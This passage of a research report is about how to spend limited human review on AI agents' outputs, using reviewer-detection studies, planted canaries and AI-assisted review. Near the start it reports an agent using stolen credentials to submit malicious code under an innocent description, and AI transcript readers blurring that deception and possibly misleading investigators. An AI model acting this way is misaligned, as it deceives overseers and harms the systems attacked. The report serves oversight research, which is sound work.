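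In effect, the AI readers were the allocation policy, because anything they overlooked was unlikely to be checked. They also made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The readers tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, the AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

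Spot checks helped less than they would with ordinary outputs. A short passage often made no sense without the events before it, and the AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which someone also had to check. METR saw no specific case of the AI readers misleading it on purpose, but it could not rule this out, particularly since about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

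Random sampling still worked for narrower questions. To find out how much of the relevant activity their transcripts covered, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work directly or indirectly from one coordinating agent. A sample this small gives a wide range, about 15 to 49 percent, but the estimate doesn't depend on what an AI reader considered interesting.

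### Reviewers who miss faults

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives reason to doubt that human checks of agents' work are wrong only through random mistakes, which is what this report has assumed so far. Thirty-six people each oversaw a coding agent on six tasks, of which two had a blatant defect, two had a silent one, and two had none. Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28 percent) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51 percent) in the second.

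If a company's reviewers noticed faults at those rates and 2 percent of outputs were faulty, they would record a fault rate of about 0.6 to 1.0 percent. Inverse-probability weighting can't correct this because it adjusts only for the outputs that people did not check, not for faults they missed in the outputs they did check. Low detection rates also weaken deterrence.

The participants had frequent reason to look for defects, since two-thirds of their tasks contained one. If only one output in 500 is seriously bad, a reviewer who reads 20 a day will see one about every five weeks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events.

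Mitchell and colleagues claim in their position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent keeps asking for permission, people develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Over a longer period, people who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill to judge it, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as evidence of success, train on them, and so reward confident summaries that a tired person can skim.

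Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to follow and authorise as they happen. They connect this to decades of research on automation, but some of their evidence on AI agents comes from users' own accounts. An allocation policy would need an estimate of how quickly reviewers' accuracy falls during a shift, which a position paper can't provide.

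Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring reviewers' detection rate by planting known errors, which they call canaries, among the outputs they review. Suppose a company adds 40 canaries to a month's 4,000 checks and its reviewers catch 28. Their detection rate is 70 percent, with a margin from about 55 to 82 percent. If they also found eight real failures, the true number in the sample was probably about 11. The canaries use 1 percent of the review budget and raise the frequency of faults from one in 500 to one in 83, which may keep reviewers more alert. But they only measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of error the company plants.

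Review times are a warning sign that takes less effort to collect. If people spend less and less time on each output while approving as many as before, or spend no longer on complex outputs than on simple ones, their attention is probably slipping. A manager could then give them a break or a different task. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records are also a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use them to judge staff.

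### Help that makes people agree

AI assistance seems like a natural way to help tired reviewers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested two kinds of assistance with 416 people, who gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. The items included unsafe plans by agents, deceptive answers and factual questions. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the human verdict.

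Without help, people were right on 62.5 percent of items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3 percent. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of items, so anyone who always knew which to believe would be right on 78 percent.

One form of help showed the person three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. The other used Google's Gemini to divide the question into parts, fill in those it was confident about, and leave the rest to the person. The table shows how accuracy changed.

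| Form of help | All items (%) | Items the model got wrong (%) | Items the model got right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three suggested answers (Sonnet) | 62.5 to 61.7 | 36.7 to 20.6 | up 7.3 points |
| Question divided into parts (Gemini) | 62.5 to 64.5 | 36.2 to 21.8 | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed when people had help, but they corrected far fewer of the model's errors. With Sonnet's suggestions, the share of items on which people were right and the model was wrong fell from 12.7 percent to about 7 percent. On detailed unsafe plans, people's accuracy fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with Sonnet's suggestions and to 84.9 percent with Gemini's help.

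Hiding the order of the candidates and the model's confidence did not prevent this. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11 percent of the time on items about deception and 16 percent on items about values. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about culture it filled in 96 percent of them, so people mainly reviewed its answers. These are comparisons between conditions, and Shi and colleagues do not claim that the help caused the differences.

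AI assistance can also improve human review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases against a list of legal requirements, such as whether a defendant had agreed to a debt. With an AI assistant that supplied citations, their average accuracy rose by 6 percent and they spent over 25 percent less time on each requirement. They raised fewer false alarms, and there was no sign that they missed more real problems. If each check took a quarter less time, a team that can make 4,000 checks could make about 5,300. The assistance may have worked better here because reviewers can look up a citation, whereas a plausible explanation is hard to verify without redoing the whole task.

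#### Routing by confidence

Another way to use both judgements is to collect them separately and choose one. Shi and colleagues tried several rules for choosing. One takes the answer with the higher calibrated confidence, and another takes the model's answer unless its confidence is below a threshold, when it takes the human's. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

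The figures for Sonnet help explain why so much of the possible gain is out of reach. Unassisted people were right on about 76 percent of the items Sonnet got right but only 37 percent of those it got wrong, so what was hard for the model was usually hard for them too. Assume that their accuracy depends only on whether the model is right. In a group of items where the model is wrong a share x of the time, the human answer is better on average if

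0.37x + 0.76(1 − x) > 1 − x

which means that x must be above about 39 percent. Suppose confidence scores can pick out a quarter of the items on which the model is wrong half the time. On those items people are right 56 percent of the time and the model 50 percent, so using the human answers there raises overall accuracy by about 1.6 points. The possible gain was 12.7. With Sonnet's suggestions, people agree with the model more, and the same calculation gives a gain of only half a point.

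Sonnet's confidence scores were only moderately useful for finding its errors. When one right and one wrong answer were compared, Sonnet had stated higher confidence in the right one 73 percent of the time, and Gemini had done so 68 percent of the time. With calibrated scores, 70 percent of the answers given a confidence of 70 percent are right, but calibration doesn't necessarily help identify the wrong ones.

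### Choosing the reviewer as well as the output

A second opinion helps most when its errors differ from those of the first. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of people and models correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models. Choosing the correct answer whenever either a person or a model gave it would have been 78 to 79 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for the two models. A company that already has one AI grader may therefore gain more from human checks than from a second model, even if the second model is cheaper and about as accurate as people.

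In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who rated themselves as more proficient in Python oversaw the agent more effectively, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests assigning reviewers by their knowledge of the subject, at least for code review.

The Hidden Utility Bandit is a model of how to choose between reviewers who differ in reliability and cost. In each round the learner either uses one of its options or pays to ask one of several teachers which of two results is better. A teacher's reliability is a number β in the Bradley–Terry formula:

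P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r₁ − r₂))

If the first response is better by one point, a teacher with β = 3 prefers it 95 percent of the time, while a teacher with β = 0.5 prefers it only 62 percent of the time. Active Teacher Selection is a method that decides when to ask for a preference and which teacher to ask.

A more careful reviewer usually provides more information per answer, but cost can change which reviewer is the better choice. A label with a 10 percent error rate carries more than four times as much information as one with a 30 percent error rate, so a specialist who is wrong 10 percent of the time is worth up to about four times the price of a reviewer who is wrong 30 percent of the time. Taking a majority vote of three of the cheaper reviewers lowers the error rate only to 22 percent if their mistakes are independent, and by less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

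There is an exception when the size of a difference matters. The careful teacher will choose the better response almost every time, whether it is better by three points or by five, so that teacher's answers can't reveal the size of the gap. The less reliable teacher will choose it 82 percent of the time when the gap is three points and 92 percent when it is five, so a large enough number of that teacher's answers can reveal which gap is the true one.

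### Rules for reviewing agents' actions

In published accounts, developers combine automatic scoring with human judgement to select which agent activity people read. When Anthropic tested its pre-deployment audit, a person read the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour and found problems that the automated auditor had missed.

Because people can't approve every action a deployed agent takes, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that they make decisions at set points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Deleting a customer database would need approval first, while a drafted reply could go into a batch for later review. This is a sensible way to rank actions by how much harm a mistake would do, but the paper doesn't specify how many of the low-risk ones people should review.

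The document also advises developers to relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many actions people have checked. If they have examined 300 actions of one kind and found no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as 1 percent. If they notice only half of the faults, it could be 2 percent. If approval then becomes automatic and nobody checks the actions later, no new faults will be recorded, whatever the agent does. A developer could relax the requirement and still send reviewers a small random share of those actions, mixed with a few planted errors to test whether they would notice a change.
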